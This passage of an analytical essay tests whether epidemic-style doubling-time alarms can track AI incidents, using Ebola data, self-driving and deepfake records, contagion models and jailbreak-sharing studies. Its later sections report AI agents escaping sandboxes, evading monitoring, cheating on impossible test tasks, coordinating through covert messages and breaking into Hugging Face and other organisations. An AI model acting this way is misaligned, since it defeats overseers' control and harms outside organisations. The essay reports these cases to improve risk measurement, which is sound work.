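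Moreover, officials observed laboratory confirmations, not infections. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* gives two sets of counts for the first 12 days after the declaration. Confirmed cases rose from 8 to 125, a doubling time of 3.0 days, while suspected cases rose from 246 to 906, a doubling time of 6.4 days. Suspected cases include people with other illnesses, and the number of confirmed cases depends on how fast laboratories process samples.

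Neither figure necessarily shows how fast the epidemic was growing. In *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026) assumed a doubling time of 7 to 14 days, loosely based on early genetic data, and estimated that between 280 and 2,520 people had fallen ill by 27 May. If actual cases were doubling every 10 days while confirmed cases doubled every 3, the share of cases that laboratories confirmed was doubling about every 4 days, and most of the growth in confirmed cases came from increased testing.

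That share kept changing. The DRC had two laboratories able to test for the virus at the start and 22 by late August. In June WHO attributed part of the increase in cases to laboratories working through a backlog of samples, and in July to wider surveillance and testing. Testing can also miss more cases as an outbreak spreads. In the city of Bunia, reported cases fell 7 percent between the two 21-day periods, but deaths rose 30 percent. WHO notes that such a mismatch may reflect missed cases or the time between detection and death rather than a real decline.

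Doubling time therefore depends on a model too, because it assumes that the share of cases recorded stays constant, as premise 1 requires. In the DRC that share changed.

### One outbreak as evidence

This outbreak shows that a curve that fits two months of running totals well can still be useless for predicting the next two weeks. But a single outbreak can't show that such curves usually predict too few cases. If the response had stopped transmission in July, the same Gompertz curve might have looked accurate.

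The outbreak also provides little evidence of how often an alarm would be right, because it is only one outbreak and the national series had no quiet periods after the declaration. There is no complete record of infections to score anything against, and WHO warned in July that the true number of cases could be two to four times the official one.

Uncertainty about the true number of cases also makes more sophisticated forecasts hard to check. Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, simulated person-to-person transmission and projected the outbreak to 22 August. When they assumed 50 deaths by late May and isolation of 70 percent of patients, 94 percent of simulations stayed below 10,000 cases. With only 20 percent of patients isolated, 85 percent of simulations reached 10,000 or more. The official total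 on 22 August was 5,514, which fits the optimistic scenario. But the projections include every case, confirmed or not. If the true number was two to four times the official total, it was between about 11,000 and 22,000, which fits the pessimistic scenario better.

Local data would allow a stronger test. National cases appeared level in August, but cases fell by 13 percent in Ituri, rose by 33 percent in North Kivu and more than doubled in Haut-Uélé. In Wamba, a health zone in Haut-Uélé, they rose from 9 to 47 in three weeks, a doubling time of about 9 days. An alarm on national counts could not have detected this, but one on each health zone's counts might have. By late August 57 zones had reported cases, and many had been quiet for weeks beforehand, so replaying an alarm on all of them could measure both successes and false alarms. The zones are not independent, because travellers carry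 the virus between them, but they would still provide far more evidence than one national curve. Mwenebitu and colleagues used situation reports that do not give dated counts for each zone, and they call obtaining such counts the highest priority for further work.

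## What AI incident counts measure

Premise 4 is that AI incident reports track AI incidents. There is no test for an AI incident like the blood test that laboratories in the DRC could use for the Ebola virus. An AI incident usually enters the public record because a journalist or a user decided to write about it. The number of reports is the product of incidents per unit of use, the amount of use and the share of incidents reported.

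The table uses a hypothetical product to show how the three can combine. Each row after the first describes a different way its monthly reports could rise from 10 to 20.

| What changed | Incidents per million uses | Uses (millions) | Share reported | Incidents | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 50 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| The product became more dangerous | 4 | 50 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
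| More people used it | 2 | 100 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Journalists took an interest | 2 | 50 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| All three | 1 | 100 | 20% | 100 | 20 |

The doubling time is one month in every case. In the last row, the product is half as dangerous as before and causes no more incidents in total. Only a change in the share of incidents reported breaks premise 4, because more use does cause more incidents. But a regulator would still want to know whether incidents rose because the product became more dangerous or because it was used more.

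### Six phases and three corrections

Abraham and colleagues try to separate the three quantities, then use two numbers to sort each type of incident into one of their six phases each month. "Risk" is how far the month's figure lies above or below the series average, in standard deviations, and "trend" is the slope over three months.

| Phase | Meaning | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has observed an incident | Count of zero |
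| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a very low rate | Low risk, rising |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than deployment | Any risk, rising |
| Endemic and unmitigated | A persistently high rate | High risk, not rising |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm | Medium risk, not rising |
| Rare and mitigated | Infrequent incidents of low severity | Low risk, not rising |

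The rule for rapid expansion is a growth alarm in all but name, because any month with a trend above 0.05 qualifies. (A low but rising month also meets the rule for rare occurrence, and Abraham and colleagues do not explain which label then applies.)

Before they apply the rules, they correct the counts in three steps:

1. **Delay.** They fit a curve to past gaps between incidents and reports, estimate what fraction of recent incidents is still missing, and scale up the latest months.
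2. **Exposure.** They divide by a measure of use, such as miles driven.
3. **Media attention.** They estimate how far incident counts rise and fall with Google searches on the subject, and keep what is left over.

They skipped the third step for self-driving cars because they judged that bursts of coverage after a fatal crash are short and don't bias the record systematically.

### A test against California's collision reports

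Self-driving cars are a rare case where the AI Incident Database (AIID), which relies on news coverage, can be checked against mandatory reports. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total miles each year. Abraham and colleagues compared the two sources.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57 percent of the months. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, long enough for an outbreak that doubled monthly to grow about fiftyfold. A few very late records probably raised that mean considerably, since 95 percent of the delays were no longer than about six months.

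The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which is not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues then applied the six-phase rules to each record separately. The two labels agreed in 15.3 percent of months. Some agreement would occur by luck, and from how often each record received each label they calculated that luck alone would give 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond luck as a share of the maximum possible:

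κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the news-based record was almost useless for recovering the phases.

The length of this comparison is uncertain. Abraham and colleagues say it covers 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74. Their percentages fit 85 months, since 13 out of 85 is 15.3 percent and no whole number out of 74 gives that figure. They also place October 2023 at position 57 in a monthly collision series, which fits a January 2019 start if they counted from zero. The comparison may therefore have run to January 2026 and treated the eleven months after the AIID series ended as months without incidents. Excluding those months would raise the agreement only to 13 out of 74, or 18 percent, so the slip probably matters little.

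The AIID and California labels could not agree in 46 of the 85 months. The AIID had no incidents in those months, so the rules labelled them "no evidenced occurrence", a label California never got because it had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months the labels agreed 13 times, against about 8 expected by chance, for a kappa of roughly 0.15, which is still poor. The 46 empty months also show a serious gap in the AIID, because cars were colliding in all of them.

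The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the AIID, which covers more than California and more than collisions. Its self-driving incidents include a navigation app's behaviour during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Small numbers also weaken the correlation. The AIID recorded about 0.8 incidents a month in the years with mileage data, against roughly ten collisions a month in the state record. If the monthly collision count has a standard deviation of about 5, which is a guess from its range of 0 to 22, even a perfectly random sample of one collision in twelve would correlate with the full record at only about 0.4, which is still higher than the AIID's correlation.

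In a third comparison, Abraham and colleagues looked for change points, the dates when a series moves to a new average level. They used an algorithm called PELT, which cuts a series into stretches with different averages and adds a penalty for each extra cut. It found five change points in the collision record and three in the AIID. Only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. The collision record's other changes, in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, did not appear in the AIID, which had one of its own in October 2022.

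The clearest failure involves Cruise, which suspended its driverless cars in October 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none, and PELT detected that drop in the mandatory reports. But the AIID's average risk score was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage. The rise could easily be due to chance. Still, it would have made an alarm on news-based counts more likely to go off just as the main source of collisions was taken off the road. The case also suggests that skipping the media correction for self-driving cars was a mistake.

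The same data show how growth in use can hide a fall in reports per unit of deployment. One regression on the full AIID series found that self-driving incidents rose by 44 percent every 37 months, a doubling time of almost six years (although a straight-line fit found no significant trend). Abraham and colleagues estimate that deployment grew about a hundredfold over the period, or doubled roughly every 19 months. On that estimate, reports per unit of deployment halved about every 26 months. Either the cars were becoming safer or journalists were losing interest in minor crashes, and the count doesn't show which.

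Abraham and colleagues calculated incidents per million miles for December 2020 to November 2024, when monthly mileage was available. The rate averaged 1.67 and showed a slight decline that was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). They take this as a sign that wider deployment, not greater danger, was behind the number of incidents. That may well be true, but the test is weak, and the rate divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

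### The case for expert panels

Abraham and colleagues propose letting people who know the technology choose the phase. The Cruise case shows the appeal of this, since anyone who read the reports from October 2023 would have learned that the cars were no longer on the road.

They also argue that the public will get such declarations whether or not a panel makes them, and a panel would at least have to give its reasons. Four days after an AIID blog post described deepfake-enabled fraud as a default business model, a Guardian headline reported, citing a "study", that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

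To show that experts could succeed where the model failed, they reasoned from the AIID's self-driving reports alone. First they removed incidents involving Teslas, which had human supervision, and small trials outside California. They then assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mostly on miles driven. Finally they read the reports to find when each company arrived or left. They picked Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023, and found that these events identified two of the most important change points.

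Abraham and colleagues proposed the idea and ran this demonstration themselves, having already analysed the collision data. They report no panel, and nobody unaware of the answer tried the same exercise. The change points in the collision record nearest to the Cruise events were in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months away, and Abraham and colleagues had not decided in advance how close counts as a match.

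The middle assumption, that cars do not become more dangerous, is a bigger problem because it rules out rapid expansion before anyone looks at the data. Abraham and colleagues concede that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. Expert panels may still be the best option, since health officials also use judgement to decide what counts as an outbreak. But the evidence so far does not show that these panels read AI incident data accurately.

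### Deepfakes and a denominator made of bookmarks

No law requires anyone to report deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people, so Abraham and colleagues had no independent record to score their results against. They used 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), dated March 2017 to September 2025. The median reporting delay in these data has been one day since 2021, which is encouraging for early warning.

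The denominator is a much weaker measure of use than miles driven. It is the total number of stars that eight open-source deepfake tools had received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with each star's weight halving every 24 months. A star is little more than a bookmark. Someone may star a tool and never run it, and a fraudster who pays for a voice-cloning service leaves no star.

They then predicted each month's incidents from this index, Google searches for "deepfake" and a curve for change over time. They defined excess risk as whatever the prediction did not explain. Using PELT, they found that average excess risk rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for the remaining 43 months. They describe this as a direct step from a dormant phase to an endemic one, with no month qualifying as an active outbreak.

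Raw incident counts averaged 0.7 a month from October 2021 to December 2022 and 6.7 a month over the next two years. The doubling time was about six months, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. From February to September 2025, the average was 13.2 a month.

The method makes an outbreak very hard to find. The regression includes a curve over time, which removes much of the growth before the search for outbreaks begins. A segment then counted as an outbreak only if its average, not just a single month, was two standard deviations above the mean, or if its slope exceeded 0.05. If the series is standardised over all 103 months, as its reported averages suggest, a 43-month segment cannot average more than about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, however large the surge, so it could qualify only by its slope. In a finer split of the same data, the segment just before the 2023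 surge had a slope of 0.046.

Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 step to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. Both tools appeared on GitHub only in 2023, so they cannot explain it. Their release dates fit the jump in raw counts better. This weakens the claim that the adjusted series showed the danger a year before the raw one.

The estimated date of the break also depends on the modelling choices. The main break falls in September 2021 when GitHub stars have a half-life of 24 months, as in the main analysis, but in February 2022 when the half-life is 6 or 12 months. In the finer split, the elevated period begins only in January 2023. In every version, deepfake incidents were more common after this range of dates than before it, but the raw counts show that without a model.

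Under the simplified three-phase scheme, the period since March 2022 is "endemic unmitigated", but under the original six-phase scheme it is "endemic mitigated". These labels suggest different policies. For the following year, three forecasting methods applied to the same counts predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month.

### A narrower question and permission to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues' framework, which does not use phases, starts from a question with four parts to specify: how many risk events occur per period among a given group of subjects that have some opportunity to come to harm? For chatbots and self-harm, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, the opportunity arises when a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is a reply that encourages these or fails to discourage them, and the period is a calendar year.

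The analyst estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources or, failing that, uses a plausible range from experts. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains. Otherwise, the analyst chooses the label based on the trends in harm and exposure.

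| Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising or flat | Escalating |
| Falling or flat | Rising | Mitigating |
| Rising or flat | Falling | Concentrating |
| Falling | Falling or flat | Receding |

The framework can also express how uncertain a label is. The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor u, and the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. If estimated harm doubles from one year to the next, u is 3 in both years, and the errors are independent, the true change could be anything from a fall of more than half to a ninefold rise. Mengesha and colleagues draw many random values from such ranges and report how often each label results.

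In the chatbot example, the doubling time depends on what is counted. A language model searched the AIID for matching incidents and found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries were individual suicides. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three safety tests that had drawn harmful replies from chatbots, and three composite accounts, one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

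| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual cases | 2 | 6 | 7.6 months |
| Database entries | 2 | 12 | 4.6 months |
| Estimated harms | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 23–30 days |

Most of the difference between the second and third rows arose because a company decided to publish a statistic. The matches for 2024 include no such statistic, though many conversations of the same kind presumably took place that year and went unrecorded.

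The framework's weak point is that the share of incidents reported can change. Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure, and they reason that comparing two periods cancels out any bias that is constant across both. But if reporting improves, harm seems to rise, and a stable risk may look like an escalating one. This could easily have happened with chatbots and self-harm, because the suicides led to lawsuits and prominent news stories during those years. The analyst can allow for this by choosing a larger u, but the framework has no formal method for choosing u. An alarm could usefully adopt the option to abstain, so that its possible outputs are "alarm", "no alarm" and "cannot be determined from the data".

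### The July 2026 surge

In late August 2026, news outlets reported that cases of AI systems escaping their users' control had nearly doubled in a month. The figures came from the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The observatory has monitored such cases since November, using reports that users post on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a paper by the centre's researchers, explains that they took this approach because laboratory tests may elicit behaviour that never occurs in real use and cannot detect a loss of control as it happens.

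The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two-point formula gives a doubling time of 32 days, with a 95 percent interval of 25 to 45 days if the incidents are independent. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain the rise. This doubling time would have triggered an alarm with a 60-day threshold but not one with a 14-day threshold.

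If the doubling-time warning had gone off, the incident curve would look the same whether AI agents were disobeying more often, more people were using them, or more users were posting about disobedience. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports that the Observatory acknowledges its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems in public.

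In late July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and rogue agents were in the news for days, which gave users an obvious new reason to post. Daily counts would help test whether this explains the increase. If incidents had stayed at June's rate of about five a day until the last ten days of July, users would have had to post almost 20 a day over those ten days to reach July's total of 306. A rise that began in early July, before the disclosure, would need another cause.

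The Observatory also found that the share of cases with more serious consequences had grown. This is some evidence that growth in use isn't the whole explanation, because twice as many users of the same systems should produce the same mix of mild and serious cases. It is weaker evidence against a change in reporting, because people who have just read about a break-in may be more inclined to describe alarming episodes than trivial ones.

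Dividing incident counts by a measure of overall volume would help with both problems. The OECD notes on its incident monitor's page that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The Observatory could similarly divide its count by the number of posts on X about using AI agents. This would correct for growth in use and in general discussion, but not for users becoming more likely to complain.

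Other records of the same summer would have produced different curves. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new AIID entries from May to July for AI incidents of every kind, fewer than the Observatory found in June alone. The OECD's monitor filed the news of the July surge as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), so an alarm based on that database would have counted more than 300 incidents as one. Some of those 306 incidents may not be AI incidents, since the Observatory collects cases in which an agent defied its user whether or not any harm followed.

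### The September 2026 look-back

A month later, on 26 September, Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which advanced models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had escaped from sandboxes (closed test environments), hijacked websites, set up message boards and tried to avoid monitoring.

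On 30 July, by contrast, Anthropic had announced three incidents in which its models hacked into other organisations during tests. An analyst who plotted both announcements together, and took "tens of thousands" to mean at least 10,000, would get a doubling time of five days or less over the eight weeks between them, which would set off almost any growth alarm.

But the two figures count different things. Anthropic's three incidents were successful intrusions into real organisations. The later total covers two companies, combines tests with real-world use, and includes failed attempts. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the episodes had caused no known harm outside the companies, so they would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

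The timing is just as misleading, because a chart by date of announcement shows when people looked for incidents. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the affected companies knew about it until the July review. Fortune (2026) described agents that made close to 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, but outside researchers did not reveal the edits until September. A chart that dated every episode by when it happened might show a rising, flat or falling curve. Adding the episodes to a database in September would produce the same kind of jump that merging two databases produced in the Ebola data, but much larger.

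Incident counts also depend on how much testing companies do. Mills points out that Anthropic and other companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small rate of misbehaviour amounts to tens of thousands of episodes. A company that doubled its testing would find about twice as many, even if its models were no worse. Anthropic reported that one new model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs, but those were adversarial experiments with tasks the model could not otherwise complete, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary use.

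Anthropic's July review is more useful for measuring growth because we know how many runs it covered. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that the company examined more than 141,000 evaluation runs. Three incidents in that many runs is about one in 47,000, with a 95 percent interval from one in 16,000 to one in 228,000. If Anthropic repeated the review regularly, with the same tests and the same definition of an incident, changes in the amount of testing or in media attention would not distort the trend. But at July's rate, each period would need about 560,000 runs to produce the 12 or so incidents needed to tell a doubling from zero growth.

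The look-back also shows that reports can multiply even when incidents are not spreading, because one discovery can give people a reason to look for others. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI's review of the same break-in uncovered further cases, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*, and independent researchers traced more of the agents' activity across public websites. A doubling time computed from the reports would look the same whether or not the incidents themselves were spreading.

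## Whether and how AI incidents spread

Premise 5 is that AI incidents spread in a way that makes past growth useful for predicting future growth. A rising count alone can't establish this. Suppose a database records 5, 10, 20 and 40 incidents of one type in four successive weeks. The doubling time is seven days, but at least four processes could have produced these counts, and what to expect in week 5 depends on which one did.

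| Process | Example | What to expect in week 5 | What would stop the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Users copy a jailbreak from one another | About 80 incidents, if enough people have yet to see it | Fixing the flaw, or slowing the sharing |
| Common cause | A flawed new model reaches more customers each week | About 80 if the rollout keeps its pace, but a levelling off if it is complete | Fixing or withdrawing the model |
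| Growth in use | More people use a product with a constant risk per use | About 80 only if use doubles again | A safer product, or a market with no new users |
| One actor's campaign | A group automates its break-ins | As many as the group wants and can manage | Shutting the group out, or its own change of plan |

Suppose somebody had prevented one of the five incidents in week 1. Under contagion, none of the later incidents that descend from it would have happened. If the cause is a flawed model or growing use, the other incidents would have happened anyway. In a campaign, the effect depends on whether the group needed that success to continue. Acting early on a few incidents therefore prevents further ones only when one incident leads to others.

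### Models in which events trigger events

Statisticians describe contagion in a list of dated events with a Hawkes model, named after Alan Hawkes, who introduced it in 1971. Each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. The rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ n h(t − tᵢ)

where the sum runs over all past events tᵢ. The background rate μ covers events that nothing earlier in the list triggered. The branching ratio n is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers, so it plays the same part as the reproduction number R. The function h spreads those further events over time. In the simplest version, its average delay is a fixed memory time M.

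If n is below 1, the rate settles at μ/(1 − n). With a background of two incidents a week and n = 0.5, there would be four a week, half of them triggered by others. If n is above 1, the rate grows exponentially, with a doubling time of

T = M ln 2 / (n − 1)

A branching ratio of 1.35 and a memory time of three days give a doubling time of about six days.

Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, examined when a temporary rise of n above 1 can be detected from a single record of events. He simulated thousands of records and found that detection depends on how far n exceeds 1 and on how many events occur during the episode, counting only those whose consequences the record had time to capture. A 50% chance of detection requires about 5.1 × n/(n − 1)² such events.

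| Branching ratio during the episode | Events needed for an even chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | about 2,100 |
| 1.10 | about 560 |
| 1.20 | about 150 |
| 1.35 | about 56 |
| 1.50 | about 30 |

These figures assume that the analyst already knows the memory time and when the episode began and ended. Few types of AI incident produce so many events. The AI Incident Database gained about 13 deepfake incidents a month in 2025, so collecting 150 would take almost a year at that rate.

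Sornette also tested whether the method mistakes an outside surge for contagion. He simulated 200 records in which the background rate temporarily rose fivefold while n stayed at 0.65. The method could report contagion, a surge, both or neither. It wrongly reported contagion with n above 1 in 0.5 percent of these records. In another 200 records, n rose to 1.35, and the method correctly reported contagion with n above 1 in 71 percent of them. Contagion can be distinguished from a surge because triggered events tend to follow earlier ones at typical delays, whereas events from a surge are independent of earlier events.

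This is encouraging, but the test requires a surge that lasts several memory times. If the background rate changes as quickly as one event triggers another, Sornette finds that the events alone cannot show whether a surge or contagion caused them. For AI incidents, both may well take a few days, since a news story can fade in about the time a user needs to copy a jailbreak. When Sornette also set the assumed memory time at twice its true value, and did not include a surge as an alternative explanation, false reports of contagion rose from 4 to 34 percent. Nobody has published a memory time for any type of AI incident.

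An analyst can estimate the memory time from the events, but with a short record this gives a good estimate of the growth rate and a poor one of n. In one simulated record, the fitted memory time was 2.5 times too long and the fitted n was 1.71, when each event had actually triggered 1.28 others on average. The two errors cancelled out, so the estimated growth rate was almost exactly right. An analyst could use this fit to estimate the doubling time but not to plan a response, because ending the growth requires preventing 22 percent of triggered events if n is 1.28 and 42 percent if it is 1.71.

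### How late contagion can be confirmed

Sornette's real-world example is the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a severe respiratory disease, in South Korea. One traveller brought it in, and it spread almost entirely within hospitals. He used the dates on which 135 patients fell ill and a published estimate that a patient's symptoms usually start 12.6 days after those of the person who infected them.

The method split the patients into three groups. The traveller infected an estimated 27.5 people, close to the 26 that contact tracers had found. Patients who fell ill from 17 to 27 May infected 3.9 others on average. Those who fell ill from 28 May onwards infected almost nobody, although Sornette notes that the estimate for them, 0.05, is probably too low. With a longer estimate of the interval between patients, the drop in infections per patient moves from 28 May to 25 May, or to 21 May in a simpler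 version of the model.

These dates come from hindsight. To find out what an analyst could have known at the time, Sornette repeated the calculation on data cut off at successive dates. The analyst would have needed data up to 1 June, the day new cases peaked, to establish that patients after the traveller were infecting more than one other person each. They would have needed data up to 11 June to establish that transmission had collapsed, which was two weeks after the collapse and two days before the standard estimate of R fell below 1. Sornette argues that no method could be much faster, because a patient's infectiousness becomes visible only when other people fall ill.

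Copying a jailbreak takes less time than catching MERS, so the wait to confirm contagion could be shorter for AI incidents. But the Korean analysis used a nearly complete list of patients, a single known source and a separately measured interval between cases. Without these, contagion would be harder to confirm for AI incidents, and reporting delays would add to the wait.

### Why most small chains die out

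Even when each case leads to more than one other on average, a new chain often ends by itself, because the first few cases may happen to infect nobody. He and Jia (2025), in *Deep learning framework for predicting stochastic take-off and die-out of early spreading*, simulated 100,000 outbreaks of the same disease. Almost every outbreak either stopped after a few people caught the disease or spread to a large share of the population.

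If a chain starting from one case dies out with probability q, and cases behave independently, then the chains from m active cases all die out with probability qᵐ. In the simplest epidemic model q is 1/R, so with an R of 1.5, two chains in three die out. Superspreading makes chains more likely to die out, because when a few cases cause most of the infections, the typical case causes none. The table compares two invented diseases, both with an R of 1.5.

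| Active cases | Chance of dying out if 40% of cases infect nobody | Chance of dying out if 76% infect nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 93% |
| 5 | 13% | 70% |
| 10 | 2% | 50% |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 17% |

Online sharing probably resembles the right-hand column, since most posts get little attention and a few reach thousands of people. On that column's figures, even a contagious incident would die out half the time after setting off an alarm at 10 active cases.

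Chance also distorts the growth of chains that survive. In one of Sornette's simulations, n was 1.10, which implies a doubling time of 6.9 memory times. He fitted short lines to the logarithm of the running total at three moments in the same episode and got doubling times of 1.7, 3.3 and 2.2 memory times, all of which would have made a slow spread look fast.

### Shared jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are the most natural candidate for contagion between users. The best-known study of how people share them is now dated, because it covers ChatGPT's first year. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on sites such as Reddit and Discord. They found 131 groups of similarly worded prompts, which suggests that people were copying and adapting one another's work. Some of the copying had few sources, since 28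 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days.

The study counted posted prompts but did not record how many readers tried each one or whether anyone came to harm. It therefore supports the claim that jailbreaks spread, but it cannot be used to calculate a doubling time for incidents.

There is also evidence that people find jailbreaks independently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many harmful topics. The jailbreaks combined simple, public techniques and affected two of the four leading models tested. If jailbreaks are that easy to find, many users could arrive at similar ones in the week after a model's release without reading each other's posts. The incidents would then share a common cause, and taking down the first post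 would achieve little.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that many developers have no channel for reporting a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports, but mostly under agreements that forbid publication even after a fix, so many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead. Others may stay silent. The terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training its members in jailbreaking, an especially worrying form of person-to-person spread that would not appear in any public count.

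Under the proposed reform, people who find a flaw would keep quiet about it for a limited time while developers fix it, as security researchers have long done with software. This would be safer, but it would create a further problem for a growth alarm. Public reports would appear after the danger had passed, and their doubling time would reflect when the waiting periods ended.

### Misuse campaigns

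Developers' reports on misuse mostly describe campaigns. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described one criminal who had used its model Claude to extort at least 17 organisations. In November 2025 the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities.

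In such reports, events far outnumber decision-makers. In another example, from Securitricks' *Poisoning the well* (2026), more than 575 malicious add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw came from 13 developer accounts, an average of about 44 each. Fewer than 13 people may have been involved. Such clusters make Poisson intervals much too narrow.

A campaign's growth shows what its operators have been able to do so far, but they may have automated the work and be about to reach many more victims, or they may have run out of targets. Banning their accounts can end the growth in a day, although they may open new ones. None of these reports gives victim numbers by date, so they can't be used to test whether early growth predicted later growth. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024. That is about two a month, but it counts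 only the networks OpenAI caught and chose to describe.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of behaviour passing between AI agents. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some found a way to leave messages in a shared software store, where others found them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) graphs when agents joined, using times reconstructed from incomplete timestamps. It also gives two exact early counts, which are enough for a short growth curve.

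| Hours since the first message | Agents that had posted | New in those three hours | Messages posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 | 76 | 23 | 1,953 |

The running total of agents that had posted was doubling every 5.8 hours, even though the number of newcomers fell by more than half from the first three hours to the next three. Neither trend predicted later growth well. By the end of 13 July, about 115 hours later, roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, an average doubling time of 29 hours. At the initial pace there would have been 76 million, far more than the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. If the number of newcomers had kept halving, the total would never have reached 100.

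The later growth came partly from greater exposure, as many more agents joined after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. A common cause also contributed. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible, and METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. A thousand copies of similar models, stuck on similar problems with access to the same tools, may well come up with the same idea.

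METR's account of a minor habit, creating mailboxes, shows how a behavior can become more common through both copying and independent invention. On 9 July one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, and received a few messages. A third agent created a mailbox about eight hours after that, and within seven minutes a fourth had looked at it and made a similar one. This was the earliest clear case of copying that METR found. A count of mailboxes would have shown steady growth, but finding out which ones were copied required reading the agents' reasoning.

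The attack spread faster. Early on 11 July one agent found a way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced it and posted the result. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. The agents' recorded reasoning shows them reading about the discovery and changing their plans, which is good evidence that one event led to others. But the spread resembled a broadcast more than a chain of infections, because hundreds of agents could read the same post. It also left little opportunity for a doubling-time alarm, because a share that starts at 20 percent can double only twice before reaching 100 percent.

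A count of the attackers' actions would have been just as hard to extrapolate. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company reconstructed 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. The only increase is from the 10th to the 11th, a doubling time of about nine hours, so a rule that required two days of fast growth would never have triggered an alert. The count fell on the 12th mainly because a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30, rather than because contagion was slowing on its own. METR does not know why they stopped but thinks an outside process probably killed them.

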